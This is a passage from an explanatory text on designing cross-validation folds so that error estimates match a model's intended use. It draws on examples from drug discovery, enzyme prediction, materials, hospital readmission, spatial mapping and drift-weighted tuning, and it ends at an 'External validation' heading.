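In *SIMPD*, Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023) compared ways of splitting data from 138 past projects at the drug company Novartis, covering 157,885 different molecules. They trained random forests on the earliest 80 per cent of each project, tested them on the rest, and compared the results with those from random splits and neighbour splits, which test on the molecules with the fewest close relatives in the data. Random splits tended to overstate the AUC, while neighbour splits tended to understate it. In some projects, though, the neighbour split was also too optimistic, so making test molecules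 less similar to the training molecules does not guarantee a cautious estimate.

In the Novartis projects, later molecules tended to be larger, more polar and harder to make than earlier ones, and they resembled one another more than they resembled the earlier ones. Most public data sets have no usable dates, so Landrum and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for a test set with these typical differences. Estimates from its splits were still too optimistic on the whole, but they were generally closer than random-split estimates to those from the real time splits. Averaging the random and neighbour results also helped, although the team saw no statistical justification for it.

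A time split over a whole public database is a different test, because the new entries come from many unrelated projects. *De Novo Prediction of Drug Targets and Candidates* used interactions known by June 2018 to predict the protein targets of compounds published later. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the top-ranked pairs are real interactions, was 0.37 in ten-fold cross-validation and 0.10 on the later compounds. Part of this drop may come from a smaller share of real interactions in the later test data, since that alone lowers the measure.

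Guo's and Sheridan's findings are compatible because they concern different uses. Landrum and colleagues note that models built from one project's data are generally unsuitable for screening diverse libraries. The same split can be too easy a test for a model that will search among unfamiliar molecules and too hard a test for one that will be used on variations of a known molecule.

An analyst can serve both uses by reporting errors separately for test molecules that are close to the training data and those that are distant from it. According to Practical Cheminformatics, Sheridan showed in 2004 that a model's performance is strongly related to how similar each test molecule is to its five nearest neighbours in the training data. Suppose the mean squared error is 0.3 for molecules with a close relative in the training data and 0.9 for those without. If 70 per cent of a project's future molecules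 have a close relative, the expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.48. For a library where 10 per cent have one, the expected error is 0.84.

Some splits are deliberately extreme. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) scores each scaffold s by

q_s = ½ rank(r_s) + ½ rank(d_s),

where r_s is its distance from the median scaffold, d_s is its average distance from the ten nearest scaffolds, and both ranks run from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring scaffolds supply the 20 per cent of molecules used for testing. This shows how a model copes with outlying chemistry. It would estimate the deployment risk only if the model were going to be used on outliers alone.

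### Splitting as an optimisation problem

Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, replace ad hoc rules for assigning clusters with an explicit objective. Their software, DataSAIL, looks for the assignment π of cases to folds that minimises

L(π) = Σ sim(x, x′), summed over all pairs in different folds.

For example, a dataset might contain four molecules, where A and B have a similarity of 0.9, C and D have 0.8, and every other pair has 0.1. If A and B go in one fold and C and D in the other, the four pairs split between the folds each have a similarity of 0.1, so their sum, L, is 0.4. Either of the other equal splits separates both similar pairs and gives an L of 1.9.

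Without further conditions, the best solution would put every case in one fold, making L zero, so the user sets a desired size for each fold and a tolerance. The user can also stratify the folds by class. Joeres and colleagues advise this when similar cases tend to have the same outcome, because the folds could otherwise contain very different shares of active molecules and make the estimate too pessimistic.

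The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance exactly in a reasonable time. DataSAIL therefore clusters the data first and passes the clusters to a standard solver, weighting the similarity between two clusters by their sizes. On a collection of toxicity data, about 50 clusters gave good splits, and using more than 150 did not improve them.

Objectives other than the total similarity L can also be sensible. A test molecule with one near-twin in the training data (similarity 0.95) and 99 unrelated molecules (0.05 each) adds 5.9 to L. A test molecule with 100 slightly similar training molecules (0.1 each) adds 10, but it is probably harder to predict because the model has no near-twin to learn from. Analysts should therefore also check each test case's similarity to its nearest training case, as Guo and colleagues did.

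In *Addendum* (2026), Joeres and colleagues compared DataSAIL's splits with those published alongside well-known data sets, using a scaled version of L, on which lower is better. DataSAIL scored lower than the published splits for all 14 data sets in the MoleculeNet collection. MoleculeNet's scaffold splits for HIV activity and the blood–brain barrier scored 0.331 and 0.337, within the range of 0.307 to 0.351 for the collection's random splits of other data sets. This fits the finding that scaffolds separate molecules weakly. For PINDER, a collection of interacting proteins, the published split did better than DataSAIL, scoring 0.007 against 0.014.

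These scores measure how well the optimisation works, but they cannot be used to check the resulting error estimates, whose accuracy depends on the cases the model meets in use. Joeres and colleagues warn that their splits give overly pessimistic results when those cases resemble the training data by the chosen measure.

### Pairs in which either member may be new

Many models predict whether a drug binds to a protein, so each case has two parts. Such a model may be meant for new drugs, new proteins or both. DataSAIL can build folds that separate the drugs, the proteins or both, either by identity alone or by similarity.

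Holding out both drugs and proteins means discarding data. Suppose the data contain a measurement for every drug with every protein, and the analyst reserves 20 per cent of the drugs and 20 per cent of the proteins for testing. Only 4 per cent of the pairs combine a test drug with a test protein, and 64 per cent combine a training drug with a training protein. DataSAIL discards the other 32 per cent because each pair has one member in the test set and the other in the training set.

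*Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* shows how much the choice of folds can matter. The study retrained four published models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a given small molecule, its substrate. The table gives the range of their AUCs.

| What is new in the test | AUC of the four models |
|---|---|
| Split used in the original work | 0.93–0.96 |
| Enzymes, unlike those in training | 0.88–0.91 |
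| Substrates, though similar ones may be in training | 0.57–0.79 |
| Substrates, unlike those in training | 0.55–0.56 |
| Both, unlike those in training | 0.52–0.55 |

The models performed fairly well on unfamiliar enzymes but close to chance on unfamiliar substrates. In the hardest test, none was as accurate as always answering "no interaction", which was right 73 per cent of the time. These models could still be useful to a laboratory that wants an enzyme for a substrate already in the data, but relying on the hardest test would wrongly lead it to reject them.

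Molecules that share a part cause a similar difficulty. PROTACs are large molecules that join a part binding a target protein, called the warhead, to a part that recruits the cell's machinery for destroying proteins. In *RetroTAC*, Ribes, Zhu Zhu and colleagues (2026) predicted how easily chemists could make PROTACs. They put all PROTACs with the same warhead scaffold in the same fold, and separately held out a test set chosen by clustering whole molecules. Their best single type of model had an R² of 0.51 in cross-validation and 0.62 on the held-out set.

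The difference in R² is weak evidence about which test was harder, because the root-mean-square errors were almost equal, at 0.142 and 0.140. R² measures error relative to the spread of the outcomes, and the figures imply that the variance was about a quarter larger in the held-out set. When folds contain different kinds of cases, the analyst should also compare errors in their original units.

### New materials

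Databases of materials also contain families of close variants. In 2018, Meredig and colleagues proposed leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation for materials. An algorithm such as k-means clusters the materials by their inputs, for example chemical composition, and the analyst then holds out each cluster in turn.

Suppose a database has four equally large families of superconductors, materials that lose their electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The families' critical temperatures average 10, 20, 30 and 80 kelvin, with a standard deviation of 5 kelvin within each family. Under random folds, a model that identifies a material's family and predicts that family's average has a typical error of 5 kelvin. If each family is held out in turn and the model predicts the average of the other three, its typical errors are 34, 21, 8 and 60 kelvin.

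The 5 kelvin figure is the right one for a laboratory adjusting known recipes. A laboratory looking for a new family learns more from the four separate errors than from their average, because the largest error is for the family with the highest critical temperature, which is the kind of material the laboratory hopes to find.

When folds are built from clusters, the result depends on the number of clusters, which the analyst has to choose. MatFold, a software tool that Witman and Schindler published in 2025, instead offers a standard series of increasingly strict splits based on chemistry and crystal structure. For instance, an analyst can hold out whole compositions, then all materials containing a particular element, and see where the error starts to rise.

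Clustering is unnecessary when one physical quantity defines what is new. Lawal and colleagues' hardest tests included concrete older than any training specimen. They also ran two easier versions, one with a random split and one in which older specimens were less likely to enter the training data but were still present. Under random splits, the 95 per cent prediction intervals from conformal methods, which set the width of an interval from errors on separate data, contained at least 94.6 per cent of the outcomes in every data set. In the hardest tests, the 11 methods that always gave an interval captured between 40 and 75 per cent on average. Intervals from tree-based models did not change, however far the new case was beyond the range of the training data.

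### Text and images from several sources

Developers of text classifiers often combine data sets from different sources, and a text's source can help predict its label. For example, a classifier for harmful messages might be trained on five collections of 1,000 messages each, in which 95, 90, 50, 10 and 5 per cent are harmful. A model that uses only style to identify the collection, then predicts that collection's more common label, would be right 84 per cent of the time under random folds. On messages from a new source, half of them harmful, it would do no better than chance.

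Holding out each collection in turn exposes the problem, as holding out people does for brain recordings, but it makes some scores harder to interpret. If a collection contains only harmful messages, accuracy on it measures the share the model catches but not how often it raises false alarms. Collections may also contain messages copied from one another, so the analyst should remove duplicates before treating them as separate sources.

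WILDS, a benchmark released by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues in 2021, made tests on new sources common in machine learning. Its ten data sets include tissue images from new hospitals, wildlife photographs from new camera locations, product reviews by new reviewers and molecules with new scaffolds. Models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on the new sources than on familiar ones. Another of the data sets, online comments labelled as toxic or not, is scored by the model's worst accuracy among comments that mention different demographic groups. That score suits a site where the sources stay the same and the main risk is uneven treatment.

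Holding out whole sources can also be too strict. If a forum has labelled its own past comments and will moderate only its own future ones, it is a known group, so it should test on its latest comments.

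## Should the same folds be used to tune and choose the model?

Analysts also use cross-validation to choose between models, which only requires the estimated errors to be in the right order. The best candidate still has the lowest estimated error if the folds misstate every candidate's error by the same amount. But if they understate some candidates' errors more than others', the analyst may pick a model that does badly in use. Tuning with the same kind of folds used to estimate the error is therefore safest, although the gain in experiments so far has often been small.

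### When a biased estimate leads to the wrong choice

Tuning is the search for good settings that the analyst fixes before fitting, such as the depth of a decision tree. In the haemoglobin example, suppose the clinics predict a blood test as

μ + w(y′ − μ),

where y′ is the haemoglobin level in the most similar training record and w is a weight they have to tune. Suppose also that the other inputs identify the patient but have no further relation to haemoglobin. With the earlier variances of 1 between patients and 0.25 between tests, the expected squared error is

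1.25(1 + w²) − 2wC,

where C is the covariance between the new test and y′. Under random folds, y′ comes from the same patient, so C is 1. The error is then lowest at w = 0.8, where it is 0.45. For a new patient, y′ comes from somebody else and C is 0. The best weight is then 0, with an error of 1.25, while a weight of 0.8 gives 2.05.

Random folds understate the error by 2w, so the bias is largest for the settings that rely most on the patient's other records. The bias also varied in the hop trials after knee surgery, where it was much larger for extra trees than for logistic regression.

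Hornung and colleagues say more research is needed on how much the bias varies between models and settings. To be cautious and consistent, they recommend that tuning and model selection also use the folds that suit the application.

### Nested resampling

The lowest of many noisy error estimates is usually too low, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true error of 10, and their estimates vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 8.1 on average.

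Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that ordinary k-fold cross-validation no longer guarantees an unbiased assessment once tuning is involved. They point out that informal experiments count as tuning too, such as trying several ways of filling in missing values and keeping the one that scores best. Analysts who don't see this as tuning are unlikely to allow for it when they report the model's performance.

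Nested resampling keeps the data for the final score away from the search.

1. Hold out one outer fold.
2. Divide the remaining data into inner folds and use them to cross-validate every candidate.
3. Refit the best candidate on all the data outside the outer fold.
4. Score it on the outer fold.
5. Repeat this for every outer fold and average the scores.

The analyst gets the final model by running the inner search once more on all the data. Different outer rounds may select different settings, so the estimate describes the whole procedure, including the tuning.

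The analyst selects a model using the inner folds, and the outer folds determine whether its reported error is accurate. The four combinations of inner and outer folds have the following effects for clinics that will use the haemoglobin model on new patients.

| Inner folds | Outer folds | Chosen weight | Estimated error | True error for new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.8 | 0.45 | 2.05 |
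| Random | Grouped | 0.8 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Grouped | Random | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Grouped | Grouped | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With random inner folds and grouped outer folds, the clinics get an accurate error estimate for a bad model. Grouped inner folds and random outer folds also give an accurate estimate here, but only because a model with a weight of 0 ignores the patient's other records. Most models would use those records to some extent, so random outer folds would understate their error.

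Nesting also shrinks the training sets. With five outer and five inner folds, the inner search trains on 192 of the 300 patients, so it may favour simpler settings than the full data would support.

### Tuning with spatial folds

*Performance evaluation and hyperparameter tuning of statistical and machine-learning models* (Schratz, Muenchow and colleagues, 2018) compared types of inner fold on a survey of 926 pine trees in the Basque Country, 223 of them infected with a fungus. The models predicted infection from 11 variables, such as temperature, soil type and tree age. The researchers made spatial folds by grouping the trees into five clusters by location. They repeated the outer cross-validation 100 times and tried 400 random settings for each outer fold, or a million inner model fits per learner. The table gives the AUC under spatial outer folds.

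| Learner | No tuning | Random inner folds | Spatial inner folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.573 | 0.563 | 0.650 |
| Random forest | 0.704 | 0.698 | 0.699 |
| Boosted trees | 0.583 | 0.699 | 0.671 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.635 | 0.657 | 0.624 |

Only the support vector machine clearly gained from spatial tuning. Boosted trees and nearest neighbours did slightly better after random tuning.

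Tuning a setting on the wrong inner folds does little harm if the learner's accuracy hardly depends on that setting, as with the random forest. Spatial tuning usually let each split in a tree consider one randomly chosen input, while random tuning usually allowed three. The forests had different structures, but their AUCs were almost identical, and the untuned forest did just as well.

The final version, *Hyperparameter tuning and performance assessment of statistical and machine-learning algorithms* (Schratz, Muenchow and colleagues, 2019), also reports no substantial difference between spatial and random tuning in most cases. It still recommends spatial tuning, so that the inner folds are consistent with the outer ones.

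The type of folds also affected the choice of learner less than it affected the error estimate. In the 2018 version, the random forest came first under random folds with an AUC of 0.912, ahead of a generalised additive model (a regression that fits smooth curves) with 0.874. Under spatial folds, the additive model led by 0.708 to 0.699. Schratz and colleagues presented this as a case where random folds would have selected the wrong model, but the lead was only 0.009. In the 2019 version, which scored the predicted probabilities instead, the random forest came first under spatial folds. Random folds greatly overstated its performance, but choosing it would have been reasonable.

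This was a single data set, and others have given different results. Hornung and colleagues describe three earlier studies in which tree-based methods lost more accuracy than other methods outside the surveyed area. In two of them, simpler models tended to predict better outside the area. In one of those two, methods that predicted well inside the area also tended to predict well outside it. This may be why the random forest did well under both kinds of fold in the Basque survey.

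### Tuning on data from another source

A stronger way to match tuning to use is to tune on data from a different source. *Improved Outcome Prediction Across Data Sources Through Robust Parameter Tuning* (Ellenbach, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2020) addresses prediction rules that perform badly on data from other sources, whose distributions may differ slightly even if the populations are similar. Ellenbach and colleagues point out that the usual method, tuning by cross-validation on the training data, makes an implicit assumption about the data to be predicted.

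In external tuning, the analyst fits each candidate to the training data and scores it on a data set from elsewhere. According to Hornung and colleagues, an extensive empirical study by Ellenbach's team found that this often produced models that worked better on further data with a different distribution. The R package *RobustPrediction* (CRAN, 2024) offers the method for five kinds of learner, but only for two-class outcomes.

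Hornung's team think this suggests that spatial tuning could improve predictions for new areas, despite the weak results from the Basque Country. The two findings are compatible because data from another source may have been collected and measured differently, whereas inner folds can only reproduce differences within one data set. Bernau and colleagues' finding that learners can rank differently on new studies also suggests that a choice made within one source may not hold elsewhere.

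Machine-learning researchers face the same problem in domain generalisation, where a model learns from several sources and must then work on an unseen one. An analyst could select the model using held-out cases from the familiar sources or using a whole held-out source. As Lawal and colleagues describe, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed in 2021 that the selection method can dominate benchmark results. When the selection method was the same throughout, carefully tuned ordinary training matched most of the algorithms designed for the task. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for selecting its settings.

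### When the available data cannot guide the choice

In their engineering benchmark, Lawal and colleagues measured how well the gains from tuning carry over to new conditions. They tuned eight methods for constructing prediction intervals on seven data sets, with five repetitions, which gave 280 comparisons for each degree of shift. They tuned only on the source data, the data available before deployment. They scored each interval by its width plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it.

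| Cases in use | Correlation between gain in tuning and gain in use | Tuned model better than default |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the source data | 0.33 | 59% |
| Different mix, but overlapping with the source | 0.40 | 58% |
| Outside the source range or in a new regime | 0.04 | 49% |

In the hardest tests, tuning was no more likely to help than to hurt. Individual effects were large in both directions, which the average does not show. For one method based on Gaussian processes, changing the kernel, the function that sets how quickly correlation fades with distance, made the score 419 per cent worse on ship-engine data and 60 per cent better on building-heating data. Lawal and colleagues explain that the kernel has most influence beyond the region covered by the source data, and the source data contain no information about what happens there.

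The inner validation data came from the same range as the inner training data, so the benchmark can't show whether a split closer to the real task would have worked better. One such split would hold out the oldest specimens in the source data for tuning the concrete model. It would test each candidate on extrapolation, though over a different range from the one the model faces in use.

Inner data also need to match the intended use in other steps, such as setting the width of conformal intervals. Using data on aircraft engines, the researchers calibrated the intervals on either whole engines or single records from engines that also supplied training data. For one method, the intervals contained 96 per cent of the outcomes on new engines after calibration on whole engines, but 90 per cent after calibration on records. In the worst-covered group of cases, the share was 90 per cent with whole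 engines and 78 per cent with records. Errors were too small on engines already used in training, so calibrating on their records made the intervals too narrow.

### Weighting folds when the data drift

When conditions change over time, the latest period may be the best test for estimating the error but too small to rank the candidates reliably. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, studies this trade-off for rolling validation with a sliding window. Each fold trains on h consecutive periods and tests on the next m. The analyst chooses the candidate with the lowest weighted score,

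CV_w = Σ w_k CV_k,

where CV_k is the error in fold k and the weights w_k add up to 1. The analyst then refits the chosen candidate on the latest h periods.

Baranovski proves an upper bound on the excess risk, which is the deployment risk of the chosen candidate minus that of the best one. Both are calculated as if the latest window contained unlimited data. In outline, the bound is

Σ w_k (drift_k + estimation_k) + c√(Σ w_k²).

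The drift term mostly reflects how far fold k lies from the latest window and from the time of use. The estimation term comes from fitting on a limited sample and shrinks as the training set grows. The last term is noise in the test scores. Its factor c falls with more test cases per fold and increases only slowly with the number of candidates.

Equal weights minimise the noise term, which is proportional to √(Σ w_k²). With K folds, this factor is 1/√K for equal weights and 1 if all the weight is on the latest fold. With 100 folds, using only the latest one makes the noise term ten times as large. For any weights, the noise term is proportional to one over the square root of the effective number of folds, which is analogous to the effective sample size for weighted losses.

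However, equal weights do not limit the drift. Baranovski measures drift by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions and cannot exceed 1. If it can grow by up to 0.05 per period, it can reach 1 between periods 20 apart, so a fold at least that far back contributes the maximum to the bound. In a record of 200 periods, with h = 5 and m = 1, this is true of 171 of the 195 folds. As the record grows, it becomes true of almost every fold, and the bound with equal weights becomes no better than the largest possible loss.

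Baranovski also ran a simulation with four inputs, because a poor upper bound does not prove that equal weights lead to bad choices. A different input was the best predictor in each past period, and only the latest change mattered for future cases. Each period had ten observations, and each candidate model was a regression on one input. As he added older history, equal weighting came to select the input that had been useful longest ago, the worst of the four.

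He compared this with multiplying a fold's weight by a constant ρ for each period of its age. Setting ρ = 1 weights all folds equally, and ρ = 0 uses only the latest fold. With 160 periods, values of 0.7 to 0.8 worked best, giving about a third of the excess risk of using the latest fold alone. With ten periods, equal weights had an excess risk of 0.023, compared with 0.066 for the latest fold.

### Earnings and flight delays

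Baranovski then applied the weights to two real records, again with candidates that each used a single characteristic. He compared equal weights, the latest fold alone and a half-life rule, which halves a fold's weight every h periods. In a long record, the rule with h = 5 is equivalent to using about 14 equally weighted folds.

The first record covers the hourly wages of full-time workers in the United States from 1975 to 2025. Sex was the best single predictor until 1982, and education was the best from 1983 on. With samples of 2,000 workers a year, the latest fold showed the change first. The change did not show up under the half-life rule until 1988, or under equal weights until 1990, because their scores still included years in which sex had predicted better. With 100 workers a year or fewer, the latest fold was too noisy, and its excess risk was three to four times that of the half-life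 rule.

The second record covers delays on American domestic flights in each month from 2010 to 2025. The hour of departure was the best predictor in 137 of the 186 months tested. In the rest, another characteristic led, usually by a little and for only a month or two. With 250 or more flights a month, weighting the folds equally worked best and relying on the latest fold worked worst, because the choice kept switching to whichever characteristic had led most recently. More data reduced this loss, but relying on the latest fold was still worse than equal weighting even when every fold used all the flights in its months, so noise cannot be the whole explanation.

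Seasonal weights did not help either. Baranovski gave weight only to folds from the same calendar month as the month being predicted. This did about as well as equal weights without noise and worse with it. When a characteristic other than the hour of departure was best in some month, it was best again a year later only 12 per cent of the time.

With 100 flights a month or fewer, all the weightings did far worse. Each fold trained on at most 500 flights, too few to estimate average delays for 19 departure times or 31 groups of airports. The day-of-the-week model, with only seven groups, often had the lowest score. Choosing it counts as a mistake because Baranovski judges each candidate as if fitted to all the flights. But an airline with so little data would also have to fit its final model to a small sample, so the simpler model might be the right choice for it.

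The differences between the weightings were small compared with the errors. For wages, equal weights had an excess risk at most 0.0019 above that of the best value of ρ, while the errors were around 0.28. Both applications also had only five candidates, and in a search over hundreds of settings, noise would be more likely to make the wrong one look best.

The half-life rule was never the worst of the three in either record, which makes it a sensible default when nobody knows whether changes will last. But with 250 flights a month, its excess risk was 2.4 times that of the best ρ. Baranovski suggests that an analyst might choose ρ by checking how each value would have performed at earlier dates. That makes ρ another tuning parameter, so the analyst would need to estimate the final error on a later period not used to choose ρ.

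## How is a fold scheme chosen and checked, and what if none fits?

Before fitting anything, the analyst can write a description of how people will use the model. This description determines most of the fold scheme, and the analyst can later check the folds against it. Sometimes no split of the available data resembles the intended use, and evidence of the model's performance then has to come from elsewhere.

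### From the intended use to the folds

1. State what the model will predict, for whom, where, and how long after the training data end.
2. List what the final model will already have seen, such as the same patients, the same hospitals or the same season.
3. Hold out the largest unit that will be new. If both the patient and the hospital will be new, that is the hospital.
4. Add buffers where the test cases are too close to the training data in time or space, and weights where the mix of cases is wrong.
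5. In every fold, repeat each step that learns from the data, using only the training part.
6. Report the differences between test and use that remain.

The fifth step applies to preprocessing as well as to fitting. Sauer and colleagues distinguish preprocessing that estimates something from the data from preprocessing that treats each record on its own. Replacing a missing blood pressure with the average, scaling, and input selection are all of the first kind. Taking a logarithm uses only the record itself, so it can happen before the split. Oversampling repeats records from the rarer class to balance the training data. The analyst should do this after splitting, and only on the training part, because otherwise copies of one record can end up on both sides of the split.

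In doubtful cases, Camacho advises asking what information will be available when the model is in use. Suppose each hospital scales its laboratory values by its own average. A new hospital could calculate that average from old records before it starts using the model, so the test can use a held-out hospital's average too, but must not use its outcomes.

### Five hospitals and three uses

Suppose five hospitals in different cities have pooled six years of records, with 2,000 stays per hospital per year, or 60,000 in all. A model predicts at discharge whether the patient will be back within 30 days, which happens after 12 per cent of stays. The hospitals will retrain the model every January.

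| Intended use | What is new | Training data in the test | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients at the five hospitals next year | The patient and the year | Years 1 to 5 | First stays in year 6 of patients with no earlier stay |
| Patients at a sixth hospital next year | The hospital, its patients and the year | Years 1 to 5 at four hospitals | Year 6 at the fifth hospital, for each hospital in turn |
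| Returning patients next year | The year | Years 1 to 5 | Year 6 stays of patients who also had stays in years 1 to 5 |

A model trained in January is used until December, so it makes predictions up to 12 months after its training data end. Testing on all of year 6 reproduces those delays. Only the last 30 days of training data need to be left out as a buffer, because in January the hospitals don't yet know those patients' outcomes. This removes about 800 of the 50,000 training stays. A full-year buffer would remove 10,000 and test a model older than any the hospitals would use.

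The same model will make predictions for new and returning patients at the five hospitals, so the analyst can train it once on years 1 to 5 and score the two groups separately. The inputs for returning patients need extra care. If a patient is discharged in March and again in October of year 6, the March stay is not in the training data, but it still counts towards an input such as "admissions in the past year" for the October prediction. The analyst should calculate that input from everything known on the day of discharge and nothing later.

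When the analyst estimates the error for the sixth hospital, each tested model trains on 40,000 stays, two thirds of the total, so the estimate may be somewhat too high. The model can't use the hospital's name as an input, because it won't have trained on any stays with the new name. If the five hospitals shared patients, the analyst would remove the held-out hospital's patients from the training data, unless the sixth hospital will also share patients with the other five.

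### Checking the folds against the cases in use

These checks need inputs from the cases in use but no outcomes. The sixth hospital could supply last year's records, for example.

One way to check a fold scheme is to compare the prediction distances in the test with those in use, as distance matching does for maps. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes a function that plots both. The function can measure distance on the ground or between input values, but only distance between input values makes sense for patients. If the sixth hospital's patients are typically farther from their nearest training patient than the test patients are, the test is probably too easy.

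Another check is to train a classifier to tell test cases from deployment cases. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a procedure in which the analyst trains the classifier on part of an equal mix of the two kinds and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both kinds come from the same distribution, accuracy should stay near 50 per cent. When accuracy is measured on 500 cases, chance alone typically moves it by about 2 percentage points, so 56 per cent would be good evidence of a small difference.

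Medical researchers have a similar tool, the membership model, which is part of a framework that Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues proposed in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (2015). *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* applies it with a logistic regression that predicts whether a patient belongs to the development or the validation sample. An AUC near 0.5 means the two samples have a similar mix of patients. That study included the outcomes in the regression, which can't be done before deployment.

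The classifier can raise false alarms. Given the date as an input, it will separate year 6 from year 7 perfectly, even if nothing relevant has changed. More seriously, it can miss a poor choice of folds. Suppose the analyst assigns stays to folds at random although the model is meant for new patients. The test stays may have the same mix of ages and diagnoses as the future ones, so the classifier detects no difference, yet many test patients have other stays in the training data. Adding each case's distance from its nearest training record to the classifier's inputs can expose this mismatch. Comparing inputs cannot show whether their relationship to the outcome has changed.

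If the mix of patients differs, the analyst can weight the losses and then check the effective sample size. Suppose 20 per cent of the 10,000 test stays involve patients over 75, compared with 80 per cent at the sixth hospital. The weights are then 4 for older patients and 0.25 for the others, and the effective sample size is about 3,100. This figure doesn't account for the stays coming from only five hospitals.

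### How precise the estimate can be

The number of independent units limits how precise an estimate can be. For a claim about new hospitals, the unit is the hospital. Baygin and colleagues warn that holding out one centre at a time gives very uncertain estimates when there are few centres.

Suppose the model's AUC is 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 at the five held-out hospitals. The mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.045. If the five are a random sample of hospitals whose AUCs follow a normal distribution, a 95 per cent interval for the average over all hospitals runs from 0.63 to 0.75. The corresponding interval for the sixth hospital's AUC is wider, from 0.55 to 0.83, because a single hospital can differ from the average. Its managers could conclude little more than that the model is probably better than guessing. These intervals are rough, because the five tested models share most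 of their training data and so their scores are not independent.

Adding hospitals would narrow the intervals far more than adding patients at each hospital. With 2,000 stays and 240 readmissions per hospital, chance variation between patients accounts for only about a fifth of the variance among the five AUCs, so ten times as many stays per hospital would make the intervals only about a tenth narrower.

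Even when each patient is an independent unit, there may be too few patients to estimate performance reliably. *Computational approaches to treatment response prediction in major depression using brain activity*, a review, found a median of 47 patients per study and notes that leave-one-out accuracy can be wrong by up to about 15 per cent at that size. A rare outcome can make estimates unreliable even in a larger sample. Camacho scored a simulated classifier on ten test sets of 1,000 cases each. The AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.86 when 30 per cent of the cases were in the smaller class, but from 0.77 to 0.89 when only 1 per cent were, because each test set then contained about ten such cases.

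### The area of applicability

When a model will be used on inputs unlike any in the training data, the analyst can mark where the error estimate stops applying. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define the area of applicability as the part of a map where the training data let the model learn how the inputs relate to the outcome, so the cross-validated error should hold there on average.

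They measure how unfamiliar a case k is by its dissimilarity index,

DI_k = d_k / d̄, where d_k = min_i √(Σ_j [w_j (x_kj − x_ij)/s_j]²).

Here x_kj is the value of input j for case k, x_ij is its value for training case i, and s_j is its standard deviation in the training data. The weight w_j is the input's importance in the model, for instance how much the error grows when the analyst shuffles that input. The index is the distance from case k to the nearest training case, divided by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training cases. An index of 0 means the training data contain an identical case. An index above 1 means the nearest training case is farther from case k than training cases are from each other on average.

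Suppose a readmission model uses age, with a weight of 1, and the number of earlier admissions, with a weight of 3. If a patient's nearest training case differs by two standard deviations in age and half a standard deviation in admissions, the distance is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5. Dividing by a d̄ of 4 gives an index of about 0.6. If the two differences are swapped, the index is 1.5, because the model relies more on admissions.

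To set the threshold, the analyst recalculates the index for each training case, using the nearest case in a different fold. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) above the 75th percentile. New cases with a higher index lie outside the area of applicability, since cross-validation did not test the model on anything so unfamiliar.

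Meyer and Pebesma tried this on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, using random forests, 19 climate variables and 25 to 100 randomly chosen training locations. The true error agreed on average with the cross-validated error inside the area, but was considerably higher outside it. The errors below are from the task they describe in detail, which had 50 training locations, outcomes between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.64.

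| Error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Cross-validated, random folds | 0.08 |
| True, inside the area of applicability | 0.07 |
| True, outside it | 0.44 |
| True, whole map | 0.10 |

These figures imply that only about 3 per cent of the map lay outside the area. The index was high in the Alps and on Norway's west coast. Fifty randomly chosen locations will all miss a given 3 per cent of a map about a fifth of the time, so even a random sample can leave out a small region with large errors. The spread of predictions among the forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not show where the errors were large.

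The area depends on the folds as well as on the model. In a second example, Meyer and Pebesma used 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. The estimated error was 0.019 with random folds and 0.036 when whole clusters were held out. Random folds also gave a much lower threshold, and so a much smaller area, because they leave test points with close neighbours in the training data. The true error was 0.022 in the smaller area and 0.046 in the larger one. The random-fold estimate was therefore roughly right for places very like the sampled ones, and misleading only as a description of the whole map. The estimate from held-out clusters was still about a fifth too low for its own area.

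A single unusual training case can bring everything near it inside the area. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) therefore count how many training cases lie within the threshold distance of each new case (*Estimation of local training data point densities to support the assessment*). In their simulations, predictions tended to be better where the count was higher.

Meyer and Pebesma call the area a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee of them. In their simulation, the inputs largely determined the outcomes, so most large errors came from unfamiliar climates. In a real application, an input missing from the model may matter more, and the index cannot detect it. For example, two hospitals can treat patients with identical records but have different readmission rates because only one arranges home visits.

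### Data from a single site

If all the records come from one hospital, every possible split tests the model only at that hospital. This is adequate if the model will be used only there. Camacho suggests that two further groups of patients from the same hospital may be enough to validate a model meant to improve that hospital's own practice. If the model will be used elsewhere, cross-validation can still estimate its performance but can't show that the estimate holds there.

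Research on schizophrenia shows how badly such an estimate can mislead. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* examined models that predict how patients respond to antipsychotic drugs, using data from several independent clinical trials. The models were highly accurate in the trial where they were developed but no better than chance in the others. According to Inside Precision Medicine, even models that had done well in cross-validation failed in this way. One explanation the researchers offer is that the trials enrolled patients at different stages of the disease.

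The researchers also trained models on pooled data from all but one trial and tested them on the one left out, but the predictions did not improve. This is grouped cross-validation with the trial as the group, and it correctly revealed the failure. A team with data from only one trial could not have run this check.

### External validation

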